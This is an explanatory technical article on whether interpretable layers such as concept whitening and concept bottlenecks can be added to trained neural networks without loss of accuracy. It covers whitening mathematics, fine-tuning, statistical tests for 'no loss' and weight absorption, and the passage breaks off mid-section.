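# Can interpretable layers be added to trained neural networks without losing predictive performance?

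## What does it mean to add an interpretable layer, and what counts as no loss?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of a chain of simpler functions called layers. Training adjusts the numbers inside the layers, called weights, until the network predicts well on labelled examples. Nobody chooses what the intermediate results mean, and in a large network usually nobody can tell, which is why people call such networks black boxes. An interpretable layer has at least some outputs whose meaning people can state. For example, one output might measure how strongly a photograph shows a bed. Since about 2020, researchers have altered one or more layers of trained networks to make them interpretable, trained the networks a little longer, and often reported that the networks predicted as well as before.

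### The parts of a trained network

One test case in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) is ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as bedroom, library and airfield. The photographs come from Places365, part of the scene database that *Places* (2016) introduced. According to *Scene Recognition with Prototype-agnostic Scene Layout* (2019), Places365 has about 1.8 million training photographs and 36,500 validation photographs, 100 per category.

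The first layer slides small filters over the pixels. Each filter produces a channel, a grid of numbers that are high wherever the image matches the filter's pattern. The next layer does the same to those grids, and so on. Non-linear steps come between these linear ones and commonly turn negative numbers into zero. A layer's activations are the numbers it outputs for one photograph. Together they form a point in the layer's latent space, which at the 16th layer of ResNet18 has 512 axes, one per channel. The last layer outputs 365 probabilities.

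We can cut this chain after any layer. Chen and colleagues call the part before the cut the feature extractor, Φ, and the part after it the classifier, g, so the prediction for a photograph x is f(x) = g(Φ(x)). An interpretable layer placed at the cut alters the activations passed to g. Whether this reduces accuracy depends on whether g can still extract the information it uses for prediction from the altered activations.

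Many of these changes start from a normalisation layer, which keeps activations in a steady range. *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) introduced the kind used in ResNet18. For each channel separately, it subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation, then applies a learned scale γ and shift β, so that y = γ(x − mean)/SD + β. During training, the mean and standard deviation come from the current batch of images. In the finished network they are constants, so the layer multiplies each channel by one fixed number and adds another. Channels that were correlated before the layer are therefore still correlated after it. Ioffe and Szegedy considered removing these correlations too, which is called whitening, but judged that it would take too much computation because it needs the covariance matrix of all the channels and its inverse square root. Concept whitening includes this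 step and adds a rotation that aligns chosen axes with chosen concepts.

Language models mostly use LayerNorm or a close variant. In *Layer Normalization*, Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016) computed the mean and standard deviation across all the units of a layer, separately for each input. Activations of (2, 4, 6) and (4, 8, 12) both become roughly (−1.2, 0, 1.2) before the learned scale and shift, so their overall size is lost. Normalising each input separately suits text because batch statistics may be unreliable when sequences vary in length (*Attention mechanisms in neural networks*, 2026). But the standard deviation that LayerNorm divides by changes with every input, whereas batch normalisation in a trained network is a fixed linear map. This makes LayerNorm much harder to replace without affecting the rest of the network.

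Fine-tuning is further training that starts from a trained network's weights instead of random ones. After changing a layer, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the network for one epoch, or one pass over the training photographs.

### Explaining a finished network, or changing it

One way to learn how the scene classifier represents beds is to study the trained network without changing it. A common method is to collect the activations for pictures of beds and for other pictures, fit a linear classifier that separates the two groups, and treat the resulting direction in latent space as the "bed" direction. Chen and colleagues object that this assumes the latent space is neatly organized by concept, which nothing in the training encouraged. Information about beds may be spread across many channels, and the directions for two unrelated concepts may nearly coincide. The alternative, interpretability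 by design, is to change the network and train it so that a particular axis represents beds.

Later papers on interpretability by design mostly cite Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019). Rudin, who is also a co-author of the concept whitening paper, describes an after-the-fact explanation as a second model that imitates the first. She argues that the explanation must be wrong in some cases, because a perfect imitation could replace the original model, and that the user doesn't know which cases those are. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time therefore misleads in 10% of cases.

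An imitation can also match a model's predictions while using different information. Rudin imagines a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so an imitation that relies on race could closely match the model's predictions but misrepresent how the model made them. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the output, can fail to distinguish the evidence for one class from the evidence for another. In Rudin's example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same on one photograph of a dog.

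Someone might accept all of that and still keep the black box because they think it predicts better. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability *necessarily* trade off. The US defence research agency DARPA had circulated a chart showing accuracy falling as explainability rises, and Rudin pointed out that the chart had no data behind it and no units on its axes. The evidence against a necessary trade-off comes mostly from tables of meaningful variables. In a project on electrical-grid failures in New York City, the performance of different algorithms on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1%. In Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules about age, sex and prior offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score that uses more than 130 factors.

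Rudin offers less evidence for images. The main example is a network with an extra layer at the end that compares parts of a bird with parts of training photographs. Such networks were "approximately as accurate" as the ones they were derived from. Rudin also argues on theoretical grounds that when many different models fit the data about equally well, one of them is probably interpretable. Even if that is true, a short fine-tune may not find that model.

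Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the belief in a trade-off to two systems from 2009, one by Kumar and colleagues for recognising faces and one by Lampert and colleagues for identifying animals. These first predicted a set of named attributes, then worked out the answer from the attributes alone. End-to-end networks, which go from pixels to answer with no named step in between, soon outperformed them. But the early systems used older technology throughout, rather than adding a named step to an end-to-end network, so the comparison is weak evidence about how much a named step reduces performance. Rudin makes the same complaint about comparing a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018.

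Some papers dispute Rudin's conclusion. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* argues that intrinsically explainable models can't solve many real problems, and cites an argument that doctors must use whatever gives patients the best results on average, even if it is opaque. *No silver bullet* objects that even a decision tree's explanation, when read off by inspection, can include many features that made no difference to the prediction. The first objection is an empirical claim about accuracy, which experiments can test directly by adding interpretable layers to strong networks.

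### What the change touches

The least disruptive change replaces one layer with another that does the same job and also makes part of its output interpretable. For example, concept whitening at the 16th layer of ResNet18 takes in 512 channels and outputs 512. Only a few axes are given names, and the rest can carry any other information useful for classification. Chen and colleagues write that this helps explain what the network is doing at that layer but doesn't give a full understanding of its computations.

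A concept bottleneck is stricter because the model must make its whole prediction from a layer of concept scores. Koh and colleagues resize a layer to have one unit per concept, which for their bird-identification task meant 112 units for attributes such as wing colour. If two species differ only in ways the 112 attributes don't cover, a bottleneck whose scores encode only those attributes cannot tell them apart.

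Other methods constrain many layers at once, for instance by forcing most activations throughout the network to zero, or by letting each word in a language model draw on only a few others. These methods don't require any unit to be named in advance. The hope is that people can trace a computation with few active parts. Because each layer works on the output of the one before, small errors can add up.

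All these methods rely on fine-tuning to recover accuracy, but fine-tuning can also make the layer less interpretable. In *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026) start with a network whose weights exactly implement a known algorithm for classifying textures. They warn that ordinary training may move the weights to values with no clear relation to that algorithm, so they limit how far the weights can move from their starting values. Even if accuracy recovers after fine-tuning, the layer may no longer mean what it did before.

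### Measures and baselines

Duke University's article on concept whitening, *Accurate Neural Network Computer Vision Without The ‘Black Box’* (Duke Today), described the altered network as identifying scenes "just as accurately as the original network". That claim could be based on any of several different numbers.

Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the network's most probable answer is correct. Top-5 accuracy counts an image as correct if the right answer is among the five most probable, which is reasonable when some of a dataset's 365 categories are nearly identical. Plain accuracy is misleading when one class is rare. If 90 of 100 skin lesions are benign, a program that always answers "benign" scores 90%. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies within each class, is only 50%. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability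 that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking has an AUC of 1. Researchers also use AUC to measure how well a concept axis detects its own concept, so a high AUC in a paper on interpretable layers may not be a measure of performance on the main task.

Cross-entropy loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer, and lower is better. It picks up changes that accuracy misses. If the probability of "bedroom" for a bedroom photograph drops from 0.9 to 0.6, the top answer stays the same, but the loss on that photograph rises from 0.11 to 0.51. Cross-entropy loss is the usual measure for language models, which predict the next token (a word or piece of one).

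Whether there is a loss also depends on the baseline. The untouched original is the obvious choice, and it is the relevant one for a user deciding whether to switch. It was also the only baseline in Chen and colleagues' accuracy table for Places365. But the modified network has had extra training and the original has not, which can hide a loss caused by the new layer. If the original scores 54.5% and would have reached 55% with one more epoch, a modified network that scores 54.5% after its own extra epoch matches the original but is half a percentage point below what the original would have scored with the same training.

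A fine-tuned control separates the effect of the layer from the effect of the extra training. The control is the original architecture, given the same additional training on the same data with the same settings, and the modified model is compared against it. If the control also gets worse, the training recipe is at fault, and the layer may not have contributed to the loss.

Training the new architecture from scratch tests whether a shortfall comes from the architecture or from the conversion. If a network reaches full accuracy when trained from scratch but not when converted, the conversion probably needed longer or better fine-tuning. This comparison takes the most compute of the three and is often impractical for a large language model.

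### How small a loss can a test detect?

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool. If a network gets a fraction p of n independent items right, the standard error of that accuracy is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

and a 95% confidence interval runs 1.96 standard errors to either side. Chen and colleagues report 54.5% top-1 accuracy for the original ResNet18. On 36,500 photographs that gives a standard error of 0.26 points and an interval of about half a point each way. Their skin-lesion experiment held back a fifth of 9,058 images, roughly 1,800. At an accuracy of 72% the interval there would be about two points each way.

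If two networks' accuracies each have a standard error of 0.26 points, the standard error of their difference is √(0.26² + 0.26²), or 0.37 points. When both networks are tested on the same photographs, Miller recommends calculating the standard error from the difference on each photograph instead. That difference is zero wherever both networks are right or both are wrong. If exactly one network is right on 10% of the photographs, the standard error falls to about 0.17 points. McNemar's test, which *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) applies to two classifiers of gastrointestinal images, is also based on the cases where exactly one classifier is right.

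Suppose the modified network scores half a point lower. The cruder calculation gives an interval for the change from −1.2 to +0.2 points. Because the interval contains zero, a paper could report "no significant difference", although the data are also compatible with a loss of more than a point. The paired calculation gives −0.8 to −0.2. This loss is statistically significant, but the result is better evidence that the interpretable layer does little damage, because it rules out a loss as large as one point.

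A weak test can easily produce a result of "no significant difference". On the 1,800 skin lesions, even if two networks had identical scores, the unpaired confidence interval for the difference would extend nearly three points each way. Krishnamachari (2026) notes in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* that a non-significant result is as consistent with too little data as it is with equivalence.

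A claim of "no loss" needs a non-inferiority test. Before looking at the data, the researcher chooses a margin Δ, which *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines as the largest difference that does not matter in practice. Let d be the new network's accuracy minus the old one's. The hypothesis to reject is d ≤ −Δ, which means that the new network is worse by at least the margin. The researcher rejects it if the entire 95% interval for d lies above −Δ. *Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) lists better interpretability among the advantages that make such a test appropriate. An equivalence test also rules out a gain larger than the margin, which someone adding an interpretable layer doesn't need to do.

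Choosing a margin is a judgement, and published margins vary. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* uses two percentage points of accuracy. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) uses 0.005 of AUC, partly because retraining with a different random seed shifts the result by about that much. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* also reports the smallest margin at which its comparison would pass, so that readers can apply their own tolerances.

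The standard error in these formulas accounts for variation from the choice of test items but not for variation between training runs, for which Krishnamachari suggests using at least ten random seeds. It also assumes that the items are independent, which several images of one patient are not. On one reading-comprehension test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by assuming independence.

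An average can also hide a large loss confined to a few cases. Krishnamachari advises against averaging over conditions that one cares about separately. If a new layer cost 20 points of accuracy on five of the 365 scene categories and nothing on the others, overall accuracy would fall by 0.27 points, about one standard error. Checking each category separately is of limited help, since accuracy measured on 100 photographs has a standard error of five points. Similarly, frequent words dominate a language model's average cross-entropy loss, so it barely changes when predictions of rare names or technical terms get much worse.

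## How does concept whitening work?

Concept whitening (CW) replaces a batch normalisation layer with whitening followed by a rotation. Chen and colleagues designed it to avoid two problems with looking for concepts in an already trained network.

### Why directions in an ordinary latent space can mislead

A concept activation vector is the direction that an analyst fits to a concept in a trained network. Schwalbe (2022) reviews more than thirty methods of this general kind in *Concept Embedding Analysis*. One advantage, according to *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), is that analysts can choose the concepts after training by collecting examples. They can then compare two concepts by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

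The first problem is data that lie far from the origin. Suppose a layer has two channels, and its average output is (10, 11) for pictures of beds and (11, 10) for pictures of airplanes. The cosine similarity of these two vectors is 0.995, because both mostly reflect the position of the data as a whole. After we subtract the overall mean of (10.5, 10.5), the vectors become (−0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), which point in opposite directions.

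The second problem is elongated data, and subtracting the mean doesn't solve it. Suppose the two channels each have a variance of 5 and their covariance is 4, so their correlation is 0.8 and the data stretches along the diagonal. Measured from the centre, beds average (4, 2) and airplanes average (2, 4), which gives a cosine similarity of 0.8. Batch normalisation divides both channels by the same standard deviation here, so the angle between the two averages doesn't change.

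Real networks have this problem. At the 16th layer of an ordinary ResNet18, Chen and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of about 0.74 between images of different concepts. They also trained a version with an extra loss that made the layer classify the concepts, but the average was still about 0.74, so a layer can contain enough information to tell concepts apart without representing them in separate directions. With CW, the average was 0.05.

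Language models have similar geometry. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) cites measurements by Ethayarajh in which average cosine similarities approached 1.0 in the upper layers of BERT, ELMo and GPT-2, and it uses whitening to correct a test for biased word associations. Cosine similarity also depends on the choice of coordinates. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) treats whitening as one way to choose them, so that the data vary equally in every direction.

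### Whitening, then rotation

Let z be the activations for one input, μ their mean over the data and Σ their covariance matrix. Whitening computes

ψ(z) = W(z − μ), where WᵀW = Σ⁻¹.

The covariance of the output is WΣWᵀ, and the condition on W makes this the identity matrix. Every output channel then has a variance of 1 and is uncorrelated with the others.

Many matrices meet the condition. If W does, so does QᵀW for any orthogonal matrix Q (a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection), because (QᵀW)ᵀ(QᵀW) = WᵀQQᵀW = WᵀW. *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation* (Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer, 2015) compares five standard choices. CW starts from one of these, ZCA whitening, which uses the symmetric matrix W = Σ^(−1/2). ZCA rotates the data onto the directions in which they vary independently, divides by the standard deviation in each direction, and rotates back. The paper proves that, of all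 whitening transformations, ZCA moves the data the least in total squared distance.

In the two-channel example, Σ = [[5, 4], [4, 5]]. The variance is 9 along the diagonal (1, 1) and 1 along (1, −1). ZCA therefore shrinks the first direction to a third of its length and leaves the second alone, which gives

W = [[2/3, −1/3], [−1/3, 2/3]].

The bed average moves from (4, 2) to (2, 0), and the airplane average moves from (2, 4) to (0, 2). The angle between them increases from 37 to 90 degrees.

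I chose those numbers so that both concepts would land exactly on an axis.

Most concepts need the second step, rotation. In one example, whitening moves a concept's centred mean from (3, 0) to (2, −1), which lies between the axes. Its length is now √5, or about 2.24, and a rotation of about 27 degrees puts it on the first axis at (2.24, 0).

For several concepts at once, Chen and colleagues look for the orthogonal matrix Q that maximises

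Σⱼ (average of qⱼ · ψ(z) over the examples of concept j), subject to QᵀQ = I,

where qⱼ, the j-th column of Q, is the axis for concept j. The module outputs Qᵀψ(z). Since each axis has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the main dataset, we can read scores as standard deviations. An average example of the concept above is 2.24 standard deviations beyond the average photograph.

Multiplying the two matrices in this example gives an axis whose score is 0.75 times the first channel minus 0.60 times the second. The two channels usually rise together, so a high value in the first is distinctive only when the second stays near its average. An input at (3, 0) scores 2.24, while an input at (3, 3) scores 0.45.

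The objective includes only the average score of each concept's pictures on that concept's own axis. It has no term that penalises high scores for airplane pictures on the bed axis. Separating the concepts therefore depends on whitening and the right angles between axes, which do so only indirectly.

### Whitening in a network that is still training

Ioffe and Szegedy left whitening out of batch normalisation partly because it takes a lot of computation. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2018) added it in *Decorrelated Batch Normalization* and found that the choice of whitening matrix strongly affects training.

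PCA whitening, a common alternative to ZCA, omits the final rotation back and orders its outputs by how much variance each direction had. If two directions have similar variances, their outputs can swap places from one batch to the next, so the next layer's weights apply to the wrong inputs. ZCA's rotation back keeps each output close to the channel it came from. On handwritten digits, a four-layer network with PCA whitening did about as well as random guessing, while the same network with ZCA whitening trained better than one with no whitening.

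The covariance matrix is also hard to estimate well from a small batch, because for 512 channels it has 131,328 distinct entries. Huang and colleagues therefore divide the channels into groups and whiten each group separately, which also takes less computation.

CW borrows its whitening algorithm from IterNorm, which *Iterative Normalization* (2019) introduced. The earlier method finds the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix for every batch, and graphics processors do this slowly. IterNorm approximates Σ^(−1/2) using only matrix multiplication. It divides Σ by its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, to get a matrix S. Starting from P = I, it repeats

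P ← ½(3P − P³S)

and finally divides P by the square root of the trace. In the two-channel example, five repetitions reduce the correlation from 0.8 to about 0.003.

### Alternating between the task and the concepts

Training uses the main dataset, with its task labels, and a set of example pictures for each concept. In a task step, Chen and colleagues hold Q fixed and update the layers before and after the module to reduce the cross-entropy loss on a batch of photographs. The module computes the mean and whitening matrix from that batch and keeps a running average of each.

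After every 20 task steps, the program runs a concept step, which changes only Q. It draws a batch of examples for each concept and computes their average whitened activations. These give the gradient G, the direction in which to change Q. The program averages G with the gradients from earlier concept steps to reduce noise.

An ordinary gradient step would spoil the rotation. In the example, suppose Q starts as the identity, so the first axis is (1, 0), and the whitened concept mean is (2, −1). A step of size 0.2 would turn the axis into (1.4, −0.2). This raises the concept's score mainly by making the axis longer, and the axis is no longer at right angles to the second one. CW instead uses the Cayley transform:

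Q ← (I + ηA/2)⁻¹(I − ηA/2)Q, where A = GQᵀ − QGᵀ

and η is the step size. Because Aᵀ = −A, the matrix that multiplies Q is always orthogonal, so Q stays orthogonal too. With η = 0.2, the first axis turns 11 degrees towards the concept and keeps its length of 1. The average score rises from 2 to 2.16, and the most it can reach is 2.24. The update comes from Wen and Yin's *A feasible method for optimization with orthogonality constraints* (2013), along with a search procedure that chooses η at each step.

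Chen and colleagues take gradient steps because problems of this general type are NP-hard, meaning that no efficient exact method is known. The objective written above is an easier case, an orthogonal Procrustes problem, which a single singular value decomposition solves exactly. But the score they use for images isn't linear in Q, and the best Q keeps changing while the other layers train, so approximate steps are a reasonable choice. Each concept step usually takes fewer than 20 matrix multiplications and 10 inversions, and they found no significant slowdown compared with batch normalisation.

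At test time the module uses the running averages of μ and W, so it is a fixed linear map, as batch normalisation is.

Later versions change this schedule. *Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Classifying Structure and Magnetism in Delafossite Compounds* (Joseph, Kiem and colleagues, 2025) applies CW to networks that represent crystals as graphs of atoms. The concepts are measured quantities, such as the angles between triplets of atoms, and the networks train on a weighted sum of a task loss and a concept loss.

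### From feature maps to scores

In an image network, each channel is a grid of numbers, called a feature map, rather than the single number used so far. CW treats every position in every photograph as a separate data point. If the maps are 7 × 7, a batch of 64 photographs gives 3,136 vectors, each with 512 numbers, one per channel. The module whitens and rotates these vectors, then puts them back in their grids. The map for the "bed" axis then shows where in the photograph the network detects something bed-like.

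The alignment objective requires one score per picture, so Chen and colleagues tried four ways to reduce a map to a single number. The table applies them to two invented 4 × 4 maps. The first represents a small object, with the value 8 at one position and −1 at the rest. The second represents an even texture, with the value 1 everywhere.

| Score | Small object | Even texture |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all values | −0.44 | 1 |
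| Maximum value | 8 | 1 |
| Mean of the positive values | 8 | 1 |
| Mean after taking the maximum of each 2 × 2 block | 1.25 | 1 |

The small object barely affects the plain mean, while the maximum reflects only one position. Chen and colleagues chose the last method because it detected concepts reasonably well at both early and late layers.

The choice of scoring method also affects what an axis represents. At the second layer, the pictures with the highest scores for "person" had dense textures when the score was the plain mean, and dark backgrounds with vertical lights when it was computed with the last method. An early layer can't recognise a person, so the axis represents a simpler pattern that often appears with people, and the scoring method influences which one. The score is used only to train Q and to rank pictures. The later layers receive the full feature maps, which can carry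 more information than the score.

### Converting a pretrained network

To convert a trained network, Chen and colleagues replace one batch normalisation layer with a CW module, keep all the other weights, and train for one more epoch. At a batch size of 256, an epoch on Places365 would involve about 7,000 task steps and 350 concept steps.

Swapping in the concept whitening layer immediately changes the inputs to the later layers, which learned their weights on the old, correlated channels. ZCA whitening limits this initial change, but the rotation then gradually changes the inputs further as it moves the concepts onto their axes. The rest of the network adapts during the extra epoch of training. After that epoch, top-1 accuracy on Places365 was within one percentage point of the original for all four architectures tested.

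Chen and colleagues replaced only one layer in each network, so they show how the representation of "airplane" develops from the second layer to the 16th by comparing several separately fine-tuned networks. This is good evidence about what each depth can represent, but it doesn't trace one network's computation from start to finish.

### Which examples the method needs

No image needs both a task label and a concept label, so the concept examples can come from a separate dataset. When the main dataset was Places365, Chen and colleagues took their object concepts from MS COCO, in which people have drawn boxes around 80 kinds of object. They cropped the images to these boxes and used, for example, all the cropped beds as examples of "bed". For general properties such as "cold" or "metal", they took pictures from another database, using only those on which all three annotators had agreed.

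This makes concepts easy to add, but the examples may differ from the main data in other ways. For example, a cropped bed fills the picture, while a bedroom photograph usually shows a whole room. The objective rewards any feature that raises the crops' average score, including those that come from the cropping. Some axes also respond to substitutes when the main dataset lacks the concept. The "bench" axis responded to slats and wood textures, and the "umbrella" axis to tents.

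### The axes without names

When seven concepts are assigned to axes in a layer with 512 channels, the other 505 axes have no assigned meaning. The concept objective does not constrain how these axes divide up the remaining space, because rotating them among themselves leaves the objective unchanged.

Unnamed axes can matter more than named ones. In the skin-lesion experiment, Chen and colleagues named two axes, "age under 20" and "size at least 10 mm". They measured each axis's importance by shuffling its values between images and dividing the new loss by the original loss, so a ratio of 1 means the axis made no difference. The age axis scored about 1. The size axis was more important than roughly three quarters of the 512 axes, but the most important was the 76th, which had no name. It seemed to respond to the borders of lesions, judging by the images that activated it most strongly, and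 doctors use irregular borders as a warning sign of melanoma. The researchers proposed adding "irregular border" as a concept, which would require a physician to label examples. Until someone tests the axis against such labels, its meaning is a guess based on a few images, as it would be for a unit in an ordinary network.

### Concepts that occur together

Chen and colleagues worry that removing all correlation may be too strict, because concepts such as "airplane" and "sky" often appear together. Suppose the presence of an airplane and the presence of sky have a correlation of 0.8 across the main dataset. Two scores that tracked them perfectly would have the same correlation. The whitened axes have a correlation of zero, so they can't both track their concepts perfectly.

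We can calculate the damage using a result from Kessy and colleagues. In the best pair of uncorrelated scores, each score would have a correlation of 0.89 with its own concept and 0.45 with the other. If the concepts' correlation were only 0.5, these figures would be 0.97 and 0.26. Moderate overlap therefore makes an axis only slightly worse at detecting its own concept, although the axis still partly reflects the other concept.

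As one remedy, Chen and colleagues suggest defining several broad topics and removing correlations only between topics. "Airplane" and "sky" could then share a topic and stay correlated. Another remedy is to stop the whitening early. *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses IterNorm to separate concept units from residual units, which let other information bypass the concepts, and notes that a few repetitions, such as two, remove only part of the correlation. In the two-channel example, two repetitions would reduce the correlation from 0.8 to 0.42.

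*Hierarchical Semantic Tree Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Classification* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) changes the alignment objective instead. It arranges 21 kinds of agricultural object in a tree, in which "Melrose" is a child of "Apple". Pictures of a parent concept should activate that concept's axis and, more weakly, the axes of its children. A second loss keeps classes with the same parent closer together than classes with different parents. This preserves some relations between concepts, but the method still whitens the layer fully and keeps all axes at right angles, so the limit on correlated concepts still applies.

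## When can a layer be replaced without changing predictions, and when is loss unavoidable?

Whitening and rotating a layer's activations discards no information, provided that the activations vary in every direction. If the next layer is linear, we can rewrite its weights so that the network's predictions stay exactly the same. In most image networks the next step is non-linear, so identical predictions are no longer guaranteed. Unlike whitening and rotation, a concept bottleneck usually discards information.

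### When the next layer can undo the change

Suppose that a linear layer receives the activations z and computes Vz + b. We put concept whitening in front of it, so that it receives u = QᵀW(z − μ) instead. Both W and Q are invertible, so z = W⁻¹Qu + μ, and therefore

Vz + b = (VW⁻¹Q)u + (b + Vμ).

If we replace V by V' = VW⁻¹Q and b by b' = b + Vμ, the layer gives its original output for every input, and no training is needed.

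In the earlier two-channel example, whitening alone moved the average bed from (4, 2) to (2, 0) and the average airplane from (2, 4) to (0, 2). The inverse of the whitening matrix is W⁻¹ = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]. Suppose the next layer has weights V = (3, 1), which give 14 for the bed and 10 for the airplane. Replacing V with VW⁻¹ = (7, 5) gives the same outputs from the whitened averages.

The same method works when concept whitening replaces batch normalisation, because in a finished network batch normalisation is also a fixed linear map, Dz + c, where D is diagonal. The new weights are VDW⁻¹Q, and the new bias is b + Vc + VDμ. For a convolution, we change the weights at each filter position in the same way, and we also change the padding value at the edges of the image, since zero no longer represents the same activations. *Iterative Normalization* uses similar algebra to merge a finished whitening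 layer into the neighbouring convolution, so that whitening adds no computation at test time.

Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved a result of this kind for whole language models. In a transformer, each token's activation vector passes from block to block, and each block adds an update to it. *SliceGPT* rotates this vector throughout the network by multiplying the matrix that creates it by Q, each block's input weights by Qᵀ, each block's output weights by Q, and the final layer's weights by Qᵀ. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that each block thus undoes the rotation before its non-linear step and restores it afterwards, so the rotation never passes through the non-linearity.

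The rotation has to pass through the normalisation between blocks. Many models use RMSNorm, a variant of LayerNorm that divides a vector by its overall size without subtracting the mean. Rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so rotating before or after dividing gives the same result. LayerNorm's mean subtraction would break this equivalence, so Ashkboos and colleagues first move that step into the neighbouring weights.

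Only the rotation step of concept whitening transfers to this setting. Whitening stretches some directions more than others, so it changes each vector's length by a different factor, which no fixed matrix can correct. To whiten a transformer's activations without changing its output, we would have to insert the module after the normalisation, directly before a block's input weights.

Ashkboos and colleagues compress a model by rotating its activation vectors so that the axes line up with the directions in which the activations vary most, then deleting the axes with the least variance. With up to 25% of the parameters deleted, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 kept 99% of its performance on benchmark tasks, and the much smaller Phi-2 kept 90%. The rotation did not reduce performance. The losses came from the deletion, which no choice of later weights can fully reverse.

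### What changes when a ReLU comes next

Image networks commonly place normalisation between a convolution and an activation function (Cho, Cho and colleagues, 2021, *Improving Generalization of Batch Whitening by Convolutional Unit Optimization*). The activation function is usually the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The ReLU acts on each channel separately, so its output depends on which directions the channels represent.

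A ReLU turns the normalised activations (−1, 3) and (−1, 1) of two inputs into (0, 3) and (0, 1), which the next layer can tell apart. If we first rotate the activations by a quarter turn, they become (−3, −1) and (−1, −1), and the ReLU turns both into (0, 0). The next layer then receives the same input in both cases, so no choice of weights can separate the two inputs.

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, showed that the next layer can undo an invertible linear change made before a ReLU only if the change reorders the channels, multiplies them by positive numbers, or both. They tested this on a five-layer image classifier that was about 87% accurate. They transformed the activations just before a ReLU, froze the network up to that point and trained the later layers for another 50 epochs. Accuracy fell significantly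 more after a random rotation than after a random reordering and rescaling.

Concept whitening should do less damage than this, because ZCA whitening keeps its output close to the original channels and the earlier layers can also adapt. But the earlier layers can't restore the old correlated channels, because the module whitens whatever they produce.

Skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, cause a further difficulty, and ResNet18 has them throughout. If we rotate one side of the sum and not the other, the sum changes even before it reaches a ReLU. Ashkboos and colleagues avoid this by rotating every block together, but Chen and colleagues rotate a single layer. Their accuracy stayed within a percentage point of the original, but this is an experimental result about retraining that the absorption formula doesn't explain.

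Experiments on whitening without rotation suggest that a ReLU often does little harm. Cho and colleagues replaced every batch normalisation layer in a 56-layer ResNet with whitening and trained it from scratch on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The error rate was 27.5%, compared with 27.1% for batch normalisation. Removing the learned scale and shift, which the concept whitening formula also lacks, raised the error to 28.4%. Without a shift, the ReLU sets every below-average score on an axis to zero, even if the average is not a useful threshold. Moving the whitening to just before the next convolution, where the absorption formula applies, reduced the error to 27.3%.

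A ReLU also affects how interpretable the existing channels are. In a ResNet-50, Godfrey and colleagues found that fewer axes matched a predefined concept as they rotated the axes away from the original channels. In a version without a ReLU at that point, rotation did not reduce the number of matches. An arbitrary rotation before a ReLU can therefore make the network less interpretable, which is a reason to choose the rotation using labelled examples.

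### Directions with little variance, and noisy batches

The absorption formula needs a whitening matrix that is invertible and fixed. Whitening divides each direction by its standard deviation, so it multiplies a direction with variance 0.0001, and any noise in it, by 100. If the variance is zero, the whitening matrix doesn't exist.

This happens in real networks, where some blocks use a convolution that acts on one position at a time to expand, say, 64 channels into 256. The output can vary in at most 64 directions, so at least 192 have no variance. Cho and colleagues found that the usual position of the normalisation layer leads to such rank-deficient covariance matrices, and that whitening them produces noisy channels.

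The IterNorm algorithm limits the problem by adding a small constant to every variance and by stopping early. After five iterations, a direction that held 0.01% of the total variance has a standard deviation of about 0.08, whereas complete whitening would give 1. The layer remains invertible, but its output isn't fully whitened.

During training, μ and W also change with every batch, so the same photograph produces slightly different activations depending on the others in its batch. The rewritten weights V' are correct for only one choice of μ and W. The running averages used at test time also whiten imperfectly. If a channel's variance is 1 in one batch and 4 in the next, the average multiplier is 0.75, which leaves a variance of about 1.4 over the two batches together instead of 1. Absorption works with any fixed invertible matrix, even one that whitens imperfectly, so the variation between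 batches matters more during fine-tuning than in the finished network.

### Can whitening make training worse?

Invertibility guarantees that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2021) prove in *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable* that whitening input data can reduce or destroy a network's ability to generalise.

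Their theorem covers networks whose first layer is dense, meaning that every unit receives every input feature. The first-layer weights must start as random numbers with no preferred direction, and training must use gradient descent. Under these conditions, the predictions depend on the inputs only through a table K of dot products between examples, which measure how similar each example is to every other.

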